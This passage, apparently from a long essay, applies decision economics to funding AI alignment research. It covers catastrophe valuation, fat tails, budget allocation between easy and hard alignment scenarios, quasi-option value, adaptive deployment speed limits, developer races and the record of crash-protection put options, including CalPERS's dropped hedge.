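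Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay to remove the risk. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most that a solution could be worth if it removed the risk completely, but a funder has to decide what to pay for research that may fail.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates what safety research costs and how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe. It measures the cost as the AI services that customers lose when a company moves computing power from serving them to safety research. In Gan's model, giving up 11.5% of those services during the final stage of development, or about two months' worth, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting risk of 75% and much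 of the rest of the scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so this price is also an estimate based on opinion.

### When the loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that calculations like these can break down altogether, a result he called the dismal theorem.

If each disaster in a list is twice as bad as the one before but only a quarter as likely, each adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite however long the list gets. If each is instead half as likely as the one before, every disaster adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit as the list gets longer. A distribution in which extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly has a fat tail.

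Weitzman showed that fat tails can arise from ignorance. People have limited data on how widely the outcomes of climate change might vary, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. In the standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions mean that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. A floor under consumption would make that amount finite, but Weitzman warned that it would then depend heavily on where the analyst put the floor.

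William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is sufficiently fat and the loss of welfare has no limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay any amount to avoid a minuscule chance of a deadly asteroid, which no society does. Robert Pindyck found in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of extra consumption has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

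These replies apply to human extinction too. Jones treats death as the loss of a life with a large but finite value, as do Growiec and Prettner, so their estimates stay finite. The loss becomes infinite again if someone gives all future generations the same weight as the present one and assumes that humanity could survive for ever. But an infinite loss doesn't help a funder with a limited budget, because multiplying infinity by 0.7 or 0.3 gives the same result.

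Finite values can be almost as unhelpful. Suppose a £10 million programme lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $50,000 to each American, or about $17 trillion for 340 million people. This is more than a million times the programme's cost. Even if the programme were a thousand times less effective, it would be worth far more than it cost. Nearly every proposal with a credible effect passes this test, so the test cannot help a funder choose between them.

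### Dividing a fixed budget

A funder who has a fixed sum to divide doesn't need to know the size of the loss. Suppose the funder spends x₁ on research for the easy world and x₂ on research for the hard one. The worlds have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the research has effectiveness k₁ and k₂, and a catastrophe would cost L in either world. If returns follow a square root, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the money, then:

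expected benefit = L × (p₁k₁√x₁ + p₂k₂√x₂)

L multiplies everything inside the brackets, so making the catastrophe a thousand times worse makes every division of the budget a thousand times more valuable and doesn't change which division is best. The size of the loss still affects how large the budget should be.

The budget is best divided when the last pound spent on each world does the same expected good, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving money between them. This means that p₁k₁/√x₁ = p₂k₂/√x₂, where p is a world's probability, k is how effective research is in that world, and x is the amount spent on it. Each world's share of the budget is therefore proportional to (pk)². If the easy world has a probability of 0.7, the hard world 0.3, and research is equally effective in both, the shares are in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09, so the easy world gets 84% of the budget and the hard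 world 16%.

The shares change a lot if other people are already paying for the easy-world research. Suppose AI companies would produce 80% of its benefit without this funder. The funder's money is then a fifth as effective there, which lowers 0.7 to 0.14. The squares become about 0.02 and 0.09, and the hard world's share rises to 82%, even though the funder still thinks alignment is probably easy.

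Returns might diminish faster than a square root. If they are logarithmic, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and the shares are proportional to probability times effectiveness rather than to the square of that product.

| Share of the budget (easy world / hard world) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Research equally effective in both worlds | 84% / 16% | 70% / 30% |
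| 80% of the easy-world benefit would come anyway | 18% / 82% | 32% / 68% |

The forum proposal to divide effort in proportion to belief is therefore right if returns are logarithmic and research is equally effective in each world. If returns don't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to the world where probability multiplied by research effectiveness is higher.

The best allocation is more sensitive to small changes in the inputs when returns diminish slowly. With square-root returns and no help from other funders, raising the probability of the hard world from 0.3 to 0.4 nearly doubles its share of the budget, from 16% to 31%. At a probability of 0.3, halving the effectiveness of research for the hard world cuts its share from 16% to 4%.

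A funder can also count other people's money directly. Suppose others spend £40 million on easy-world research and nothing on hard-world research, and the funder has £10 million. With the original beliefs and square-root returns, the best division of the combined £50 million puts about 16% (£7.8 million) into hard-world research. The funder should therefore spend 78% of its own budget there. This is close to the earlier 82%, but the two methods can differ widely. If others spend only £5 million on easy-world research, the best division of the combined £15 million puts about £2.3 million into hard-world research, or 23% of the funder's budget.

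### When half a solution is worth nothing

The argument for spreading money depends on diminishing returns, and alignment researchers disagree about whether they apply. One post on a research forum argued that the field should diversify as investors do, because a field that puts everything into its favourite approach fails if that approach fails. A commenter replied that investors diversify to reduce the variability of their returns, whereas AI safety aims to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. For that purpose, what matters is how much each additional researcher contributes.

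The commenter expected returns to increase at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and to diminish only once a field has enough people. He also suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only when it is fully mature, in which case it could be right to put everything into the most promising path. He still leaned towards a varied portfolio, mainly because of what the field would learn from it.

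An example with a fixed threshold shows how much this matters. Suppose a funder has £100 million, and the hard-world programme is useless until it receives £40 million, after which more money adds nothing. Easy-world research still has square-root returns. A finished hard-world programme has a benefit of 1 if alignment is hard, and spending the whole £100 million on easy-world research has a benefit of 1 if alignment is easy. The probabilities of the hard and easy worlds are again 0.3 and 0.7.

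| Easy world / hard world (£ million) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.70 |
| 84 / 16 | 0.64 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.84 |

The division that was best under square-root returns is now the worst of the three. The £16 million achieves nothing in the hard world and is no longer available for research that would help in the easy world. The funder should either fund the hard-world programme to completion or not fund it at all, and completing it is better if it costs less than about £67 million.

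Splitting money between theories about a world where alignment is hard can be just as wasteful. If two rival theories each need £60 million to be of any use, giving £50 million to each produces nothing, while giving £60 million to one might produce something useful.

The threshold applies to a programme's total funding, not to one funder's grant. A £16 million contribution is useful if other funders will provide the remaining £24 million, so funders need to know one another's plans. It can also be worthwhile as the first stage of the full programme.

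## Does uncertainty favour waiting, and who decides when waiting ends?

A foundation that spends £10 million on a theory of alignment cannot get the money back if the theory fails. A company that deploys a dangerous AI system may be unable to reverse the damage. Both acts are irreversible, so the rule that uncertainty is a reason to wait seems to apply to both. But delaying deployment can prevent a catastrophe, whereas delaying research saves only money and leaves less time to find a solution.

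*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a similar conflict in environmental policy. If a government makes power stations install filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the money spent on the filters can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. But pollution could permanently ruin lakes in the meantime, and that is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest. The strength of each reason depends on how uncertain the costs and benefits are and how quickly people will learn more.

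According to *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the cost of a policy often matters more in environmental models than the damage it would prevent. This is a weak argument for delaying alignment research, which is cheap compared with the damage it might prevent. Delaying deployment is more like a costly environmental policy, because people never get back the benefits that a safe system would have brought them in the meantime.

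### The value of learning before deployment

Economists worked out in 1974 when irreversible damage justifies delay. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the name quasi-option value to what such planners leave out. If A is the value of acting later, B is the value of never acting, and E stands for an average weighted by probability, then:

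quasi-option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A decision-maker can expect one payoff from learning the facts before choosing and another from choosing on averages alone. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the first minus the second is never negative and is formally the same as Dixit and Pindyck's option to postpone an investment.

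Suppose a government can let a company deploy an AI system now or in a year. Deploying it now would bring society £5 billion in the first year. After that, the system is worth £100 billion if it is safe but does £200 billion of damage if it is dangerous, and the probability that it is dangerous is 0.3. Its average value after the first year is therefore 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = £10 billion. Deploying now is worth £15 billion on average and deploying in a year is worth £10 billion, so there seems to be no reason to wait.

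If the government will know in a year whether the system is dangerous, it can wait and allow the system only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 100 = £70 billion, and the quasi-option value is 70 − 10 = £60 billion.

A high quasi-option value does not always justify delay. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused this value with the overall advantage of waiting. If the first-year benefit were £65 billion instead of £5 billion, the quasi-option value would still be £60 billion, but deploying immediately would be worth £75 billion and waiting only £70 billion.

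Fisher and Hanemann also pointed out that someone usually has to do research to get the information, as biologists do to learn whether the plants in a threatened forest have medical uses. In the AI example with a first-year benefit of £5 billion, the government would learn nothing from a year's delay without research, so it might as well allow deployment now. If research could settle the question within the year, the government should delay deployment and start the research immediately, paying up to 70 − 15 = £55 billion for it. Even research that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth up to £29 billion.

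A worse catastrophe does not always make this research more valuable. If the possible damage were £1,000 billion, a government that expected to learn nothing would never allow deployment. Perfect research would be worth £70 billion, because it would let society use the system if it were safe. Greater possible damage would not change that figure. This limit applies only to those who can refuse deployment, so it does not apply to a foundation.

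There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but this effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to other countries. However, in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year's learning was over 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water.

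### Why limit speed instead of size?

Sometimes people can learn about a risk only by taking some of it. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the oil is worth extracting. This strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how quickly the information comes. AI developers may face the same problem. At level 7 of Martin's difficulty scale, researchers need to experiment on systems that are dangerous but still containable, and someone has to build those systems first.

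Koh and Sanguanmoo model both ways of learning. A company scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale it back down. The company and a regulator learn more as the scale increases and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

Suppose the company can deploy up to 10 units of an AI system over two years. Each unit brings £1 billion a year if the system is safe and does £2 billion of damage a year if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is again 0.3. The company receives all the gains but bears only half the damage. The company must deploy at least 2 units in the first year to find out whether the system is safe.

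| Plan | Expected value to society (£ billion) | Expected value to the company (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy 10 units at once | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Deploy 2 units, then 10 if the system is safe | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Deploy nothing, then 10 units in the second year | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Never deploy more than 2 units | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The company would deploy all 10 units at once, although starting with 2 would be better for society. A permanent limit of 2 units would avoid most of the damage but lose nearly all the benefit. The best rule is a limit of 2 in the first year, which the regulator raises to 10 if the system turns out to be safe. This rule keeps open the option to stop without giving up the larger deployment.

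Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps scale at the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it ran the company itself. The company may always go more slowly.

Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company learns privately and however much it likes risk. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than choose the scale itself, and the speed limit gives society at least as good a result. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Society should welcome this, because information that deters a company so willing to gamble should also concern society.

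The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule with these guarantees that the regulator would never have reason to replace. For example, a rule that also paid the company to grow towards the limit would discourage it from stopping when it learned bad news, so the regulator would later want to cancel the payments.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the limit completely. The regulator must also start with a sound estimate of the danger, because the guarantee covers its ignorance about the company but not its mistaken beliefs about the technology. The model has only one company, so no rival can move ahead while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it.

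An extension to the model adds research that can make a dangerous technology safe, on the assumption that this is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is in wide use. In the example, a year of research might have a 50% chance of making a dangerous system safe, but only if the company has deployed no more than 2 units. Under the speed limit, the research raises the expected value to society from £6 billion to £8.1 billion. It also raises the company's expected value from starting with 2 units from £7.2 billion to £9 billion. That is more than the £8 billion it expects from deploying 10 at once, so a company that counted on the research would hold back even without a limit. But if the research had only a 20% chance of success, starting with 2 units would be worth about £7.9 billion to the company, so without a limit it would deploy 10 at once and the research would achieve nothing.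 A funder of research with a low chance of success therefore depends on someone else to slow deployment.

### Two rivals who share the catastrophe

The race that Tan models has no regulator. Two developers can each pay a cost I to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy gains a prize V if the system is safe, which has a probability of p. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D. With no prize for second place, each developer compares two expected payoffs:

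- deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- let the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs and so does not affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/p. A developer with no rival could avoid the catastrophe by doing nothing, so it would break even by deploying only if V reached (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

If I is 1 and p is 0.8, the thresholds are:

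| Loss to each developer (D) | Prize at which a developer deploys to beat its rival | Prize at which that developer breaks even | Prize at which both developers together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Suppose the prize is 2 and D is 10. A developer expects to lose 1.4 if it deploys first and 2 if it lets its rival deploy, so it deploys. If D is 100, the expected losses are 19.4 and 20. Deploying first is better by 0.6 in both cases, so making the catastrophe ten times as bad doesn't change the decision.

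In option theory, waiting is usually more attractive when the possible loss is larger. In Tan's model, however, the developer still bears the loss if it waits, because its rival deploys instead. Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and they do not depend on how uncertain the prize is, so the model does not calculate the value of the option to wait.

Tan proposes to restore caution by making the developer that deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D. This would raise its threshold to the point where both developers together break even, but Tan accepts that nobody could provide security for twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan also suggests that a developer could lose a deposit whenever it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This deposit could be smaller because the developer would lose it even if the system didn't fail, whereas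 it would owe 2D only after a failure. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose the deposit, 2(1 − p)D would be enough, which is 4 instead of 20 when D is 10 and p is 0.8.

### Does holding back leave the risk unchanged?

The size of the catastrophe cancels out of Tan's calculation because a developer that holds back is certain its rival will deploy, with the same chance of success. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, and both developers get nothing if neither deploys, the threshold for deploying first becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D)/p.

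| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (q) | Threshold if D is 10 | Threshold if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

When D is 100, even a 10% chance that holding back prevents deployment triples the threshold. The size of the catastrophe matters unless the rival is certain to deploy.

The rival's decision also depends on what it expects the other developer to do. If the prize is 2, neither developer gains by deploying when each expects the other to hold back, but both hurry when each expects the other to deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a similar choice facing two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where a country that accelerates develops a riskier system. If the harm the countries expect from the technology exceeds the advantage of being first, they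 may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan responds that this describes countries that have not yet begun to race. The distinction is fair, but a rival that is already racing may still be able to stop.

Holding back can also change how safe the eventual system is. Tan assumes that p rises with research time according to p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast researchers learn. If five years of research gives a p of 0.8, another 11 months would raise it to 0.85. A developer whose restraint gave its rival those extra months would have a threshold of about 1.9 when D is 10 and 7.5 when D is 100.

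If the rival is less careful, holding back makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer with a p of 0.8 that expects its rival to deploy at 0.75 has a threshold of about 0.6 when D is 10. When D is 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop its rival from deploying. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. Developers that believe they are the safest therefore have the most reason to hurry, even if they are wrong.

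*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the risk also depends on who wins. Each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. When one competitor cuts safety to get ahead, the others have a reason to do the same. A competitor that shows restraint could weaken that pressure or could lose to a less careful one.

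Tan's result is convincing for a developer that is sure an equally careful rival is about to deploy, but it does not follow that developers in general will ignore the size of a catastrophe. Tan expects that reliable monitoring could let a leading developer slow down if it showed that the rival was far behind. Monitoring that showed the rival was nearly ready could instead cause a rush to deploy.

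Tan argues that a limited disaster would not slow a race, because it would only make people expect a larger D. But a disaster could also be evidence that alignment is hard, which would lower p. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the deployment threshold in the model rises from 1.25 to 2.5, so developers become a little more cautious. With D at 10, the break-even prize rises much more, from 3.75 to 17.5. A prize of 5 would then no longer justify deployment, but the rivals would deploy anyway because it is still above the threshold. In a close race, a funder can therefore expect less from evidence of danger than from research that makes systems safer.

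### Who controls the expiry date?

The option to expand an alignment programme expires when someone deploys a dangerous system before the research has produced a solution. The funder pays the premium for this option, but developers decide when it expires.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's conditions for treating a series of decisions as a real option. The holder needs a credible right, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision to make later. A foundation has a credible right to expand its own research, but no right to make a developer wait for the results.

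The risk that a developer deploys a dangerous system too early can remove most of the option's value. In the earlier example, a £10 million programme and a perfect test of whether alignment is hard were together worth £35 million after costs, assuming that the £100 million expansion would finish in time. Suppose there are five developers and, if alignment is hard, each has an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system before the expansion finishes. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the funder has already spent the £100 million by then, the option is worth about £4 million. With seven developers, the chance is 52%, and the funder expects to lose about £4 million.

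Developers watch one another, so their decisions are not really independent. One developer's caution might spread, or one deployment might prompt others to rush. But a funder needs all of them to wait, and one developer's voluntary pause does not bind the rest.

A funder that cannot control the deadline may do better to commit early. Suppose it gives hard alignment a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3. With no risk of an early deployment, paying for the small programme and waiting for the test is worth £50 million, and committing to both stages now is worth £20 million. With five developers, any of which might deploy early, waiting is worth only £9 million. If starting immediately would let the research finish in time, the funder should commit now, even though it will sometimes pay for a large programme that nobody needs.

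The funder could also pay to postpone the deadline, for example by funding ways to monitor developers or enforce a speed limit. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and the funder waits for the test, each ten-percentage-point fall in the chance of an early deployment adds £7.5 million to the option's value, so work on delaying deployment could be a better use of some of the money than more alignment research.

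Some funders have more control over deployment than a foundation does. OpenAI, which helps fund the Alignment Project, decides when to deploy its own systems but cannot make its rivals wait. A government can fund research and restrict deployment by law, but the law may not apply to a developer in another country.

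## What has buying protection against market crashes cost and returned?

Investors who fear a stock-market crash can buy protection every month, usually as a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a stated price, called the strike price, by a stated date. Nearly forty years of prices show what this protection has cost, whereas nobody sells a contract that pays out if alignment turns out to be hard.

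A fund that wants protection only against disasters buys puts with a strike price far below the market, because they are cheap. For example, a fund that owns $1 billion of shares might pay $5 million for the right to sell them for $700 million in a year's time. The $5 million is close to the price that Dean Curnutt, whose firm designs such hedges, gave in Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*.

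| Change in share prices | Payout from the put ($ million) | Fund with the put ($ million) | Fund without it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 0 | 1,095 | 1,100 |
| Down 20% | 0 | 795 | 800 |
| Down 40% | 100 | 695 | 600 |
| Down 60% | 300 | 695 | 400 |

The fund loses $5 million on the protection in most years, but it can't end a year with less than $695 million. Whether the protection is good value depends on how often shares crash. If shares fall by 40% once every 25 years and never otherwise fall by more than 30% in a year, the fund pays $125 million in premiums for each $100 million it receives. If the crash comes every 15 years, it pays only $75 million.

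The fund can also sell the put before it expires. In a panic, traders expect larger price swings and will pay more for any put, even one whose strike price is still far below the market price. The former options trader Nassim Taleb recalls an extreme case in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Options that had sold for 5 cents traded at up to $38, although the market never came close to the strike price.

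### The record since the 1980s

In *The Best of Strategies for the Worst of Times*, Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2019) calculated the returns from buying one-month puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, every month from 1985 to 2018 and holding them until they expired. The index fell by more than 15% eight times in that period. The puts gained in all eight falls, but over the whole period the strategy lost 7.4% a year relative to cash, before trading costs. The falls took up only 14% of the days, and the premiums paid during the rest of the time outweighed the gains.

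These puts were expensive because their strike price was the current level of the index, so they paid out after even a small fall. Harvey and colleagues also tested cheaper puts with strike prices 5% and 10% below the market, using data from 1996 onwards. Those puts lost less overall but did not gain reliably when the market fell, and the 10% puts lost money in most falls. When the investor spent 1% of their wealth on puts each month, those with a strike price at the market level gave the best protection.

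Cheaper puts often fail because many large falls are slow. If shares fall by 4% a month for a year, an investor loses 39%, but buying a new one-month put every month with a strike price 5% below the market pays nothing. Even the more expensive puts made most of their gains in short bursts, such as October 2008. Once a fall has begun, each new month's puts cost more.

Large falls are rare, so *The Best Defensive Strategies* (Baltussen, Martens and van der Linden, 2026) uses data going back to 1800. A global portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds fell by more than 20% eight times between then and 2021, losing 37.6% on average, but only two of those falls came after 1985. However, as Powell points out in *Portfolio insurance*, the study's data on puts begin in 1986 and cover only four large falls in share prices. Its evidence from before 1986 is therefore only about the alternatives to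 puts.

The puts that Baltussen and colleagues studied had a strike price 5% below the market and lost 2.5% a year. That figure is not comparable with the 7.4% loss, because the strike prices differ and the study adjusted every strategy to the same volatility. When share prices fell by more than 20%, the puts gained 13.7%, more than any other defence in the study. When the researchers included every fall of more than 2%, the puts ranked fifth.

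IFA, an American investment adviser, gives the study's results for several alternatives:

| Defence | Falls measured | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-following: buying what has risen and selling what has fallen | The eight large falls of the 60/40 portfolio | +19.3% |
| A mix of defensive investments that the researchers designed | The same eight | +16.6% |
| Gold | The same eight | −2.4% |
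| Government bonds | The 12 largest falls in share prices since 1800 | −3.5% relative to cash |

Trend-following works best in the long declines that puts don't protect against. It lost 1.1% in the crash of early 2020, which ended before the strategy could adjust.

These returns leave out trading costs, which would be high for the two most successful strategies. Baltussen and colleagues work for investment firms that sell related products, and most of Harvey's co-authors worked for Man Group, which runs trend-following funds. AQR, an investment firm that also sells such strategies, prefers them to puts in *Tail Risk Hedging*. The returns on the alternatives deserve more caution than the losses on puts, which are credible because they come from published indexes.

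### Why a losing hedge can still help

Taleb argues that investors who count the cost of insurance should also count the returns on whatever it allowed them to own. An investor with good protection might hold more shares than they would otherwise dare to. Protection can also help an investor whose shareholding stays the same, because large losses do disproportionate damage to long-run growth. A portfolio that loses 50% has to gain 100% to recover.

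Suppose shares gain 10% a year for 19 years and lose 50% in one year. An investor spends 1% of the portfolio on puts every year, and the puts pay out only in the crash. Fairly priced puts would pay 20 times the yearly premium. If they pay 15 times the premium, the investor gets back three-quarters of what they spent. The table compares this hedge with one that pays 5 times the premium, and with holding some cash that earns no interest.

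| Portfolio | Loss in the crash year | Value of £100 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 50% | £306 |
| Shares, with puts that pay 15 times the premium | 35.5% | £326 |
| 71% shares, 29% cash | 35.5% | £237 |
| Shares, with puts that pay 5 times the premium | 45.5% | £275 |
| 91% shares, 9% cash | 45.5% | £285 |

The first hedge loses money on its own but leaves the investor richer, because more of the portfolio survives the crash and can grow afterwards. (Extinction differs from a crash partly because no growth can follow it.) In this example, puts increase the final value if they pay more than about 11 times the premium.

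The second hedge is worse than holding a little cash. Roni Israelov's *Pathetic Protection* (2019) found that this is the usual result in practice. Puts were generally less effective at reducing losses than holding fewer shares, and could even make losses worse unless investors timed their purchases well. Judging a hedge by the whole portfolio therefore doesn't always favour the hedge, and it requires a comparison with the cheapest other way to reduce the same risk.

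### Are puts overpriced?

Economists have argued for over twenty years about whether puts cost too much. The best-known figures come from Oleg Bondarenko, who calculated in 2003 that puts with a strike price at the market level had returned an average of −40% a month, and those with strike prices far below it had returned −95%.

Buyers of puts normally lose some money even at a fair price, because shares tend to rise and a put is a bet that they will fall. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2008), in *Understanding Index Option Returns*, doubted that the data could show whether buyers had lost more than a fair price would explain. In their 215 months of prices, from August 1987 to June 2005, puts with a strike price 6% below the market returned an average of −57% a month.

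They then simulated 25,000 histories of the same length in which the Black-Scholes formula set the price of every put, so the puts were fairly priced. Their expected return was about −21% a month, but the average return in a single history varied widely, from −65% to +28% in the middle 90% of the histories. The real figure of −57% lies within that range, so it could have been bad luck. When the simulation also let volatility change over time, about a quarter of the histories were at least as bad for buyers as the real one.

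A simpler example shows why we can learn so little from 18 years of data. Suppose a crash has a 5% chance each year, and a put pays 20 times its yearly premium in a crash and nothing otherwise. The put is fairly priced, but there is a 40% chance that no crash happens in 18 years and the buyer loses every premium. If the yearly chance of a crash were only 2.5%, the put would cost twice its fair price, and the chance of 18 years without a crash would be 63%. Eighteen years without a crash are therefore only weak evidence that the put is overpriced.

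The real returns were just as unstable, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different years. Broadie and colleagues found that the 6% puts lost an average of 85.5% a month between January 1995 and September 2000, then gained 67.2% a month until February 2003.

Broadie and colleagues did not prove that puts were fairly priced. For puts closer to the market price, fewer than 3% of the simulated Black-Scholes histories were as bad as the real one. Some combinations of options also did worse than their simple models could explain, until they added a reward for the risk of sudden price jumps. Of the puts they tested, their argument was strongest for those furthest below the market, which had seemed the most overpriced. They left out puts more than 6% below the market because too many prices were missing. There is therefore even less evidence about puts that protect only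 against disasters.

Later research has not settled whether puts are overpriced. Chambers, Foy and colleagues (2014), in *Index Option Returns*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2012 and found that put returns were generally too low to fit the pricing models. They concluded that buyers of crash protection may be paying a significant extra premium. *Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks in the Cross-Section* attributes the low returns mainly to the reward sellers receive for bearing the risk of changes in volatility, which would justify the high price of puts.

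In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) extended the record back to 1926 by imitating puts with a strategy of betting against the market and increasing the bet as prices fell. After they allowed for the general rise in share prices, the imitation puts had earned about zero. Real puts did much worse until around 2010 but have since also earned about zero. Dew-Becker and Giglio think dealers once charged extra for the risk of selling puts and that easier trading has since removed most of that charge.

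If they are right, buyers overpaid for two decades and now pay a fair price. But they accept that investors may fear a disaster that has not yet happened, in which the imitation puts would not work. In that case, even a century of data would not be enough to show what real protection is worth.

Economists still disagree about whether the premiums on puts were fair, even though they have monthly market prices and several crashes to study. A foundation that pays £10 million a year to keep a hard-alignment programme going has no market price and no past catastrophes to compare it with, so it probably can't tell from its own record whether it is paying too much.

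### The CalPERS hedge

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest pension fund in the United States, hired two firms in August 2017 to protect it against a crash. The larger hedge, run by Universa, which Taleb advises, covered about $5 billion of CalPERS's $200 billion in shares at its peak. CalPERS decided to end the programme in October 2019, and Universa's hedge was gone by January 2020. When share prices fell sharply that March because of the pandemic, Universa's fund returned 3,612%, and CalPERS missed a payout of more than $1 billion. The other firm, LongTail Alpha, had persuaded CalPERS to wait before ending its hedge, which Bloomberg reported made several hundred million dollars.

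Institutional Investor put the cost of the programme at about 0.05% a year. This must be a share of the whole fund, then worth about $350 billion, because 0.05% of $5 billion is only $2.5 million, and CalPERS paid Universa $22.5 million in fees alone in the year to June 2019. Bloomberg reported that the two hedges together reduced the fund's return that year by 0.04%, or roughly $140 million.

The two sides disagree about the annual cost as a share of the amount protected. Ben Meng, who became chief investment officer in 2019, said it was 3% to 5%. Universa said its own hedge had cost 1% to 1.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*. With $5 billion protected, a $1 billion payout would cover four to seven years of premiums on Meng's figures, at $150 million to $250 million a year, and 13 to 20 years on Universa's. Share prices also fell very suddenly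 in October 1987 and October 2008, so the three crashes were about 21 and 11 years apart. At that rate, the hedge would have roughly broken even on Universa's figures and lost money on Meng's.

Meng defended his decision at CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020) in April. He argued that the hedge would cost about half of the 6% to 7% a year that CalPERS expected from its shares, and that the options market was too small to protect such a large fund. CalPERS also had other defences, with 15% of the fund in shares weighted by characteristics other than company size and 10% in long-term government bonds. Meng said these holdings reduced the fund's losses by more than $11 billion between 21 February and 23 March.

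He was right about scale, because a payout of $1 billion would have covered about 1.5% of the $67 billion the fund was down at one point. He also said he would have ended the hedge even if he had known the pandemic was coming, because he could then have bet directly against shares. That argument is less convincing, because people buy hedges to protect against crashes they don't know are coming.

Naked Capitalism's *Press Ferrets Out More Falsehoods by CalPERS CIO Ben Meng* (2020) argued in reply that CalPERS did not have to choose between the puts and the other holdings and should have kept both. Taleb asserted that those holdings would have cost CalPERS $30 billion in lost returns in earlier years. But by Meng's own figures for the year to June 2019, the holdings made a relative gain of about $2 billion, while the puts cost 0.07% of the fund.

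According to Institutional Investor's sources, CalPERS had compared the hedge with the same benchmark as the whole fund, so the premiums looked like just another cost. A crash hedge will look bad on that measure almost every year, even when it works as intended. A consultant had reminded the board of this in August 2019, two months before the decision. The research firm Alpha Architect says a hedge that keeps losing money is hard to maintain, whatever its theoretical benefits. An investor who drops the hedge before a crash has paid the premiums but gets no payout from the crash.

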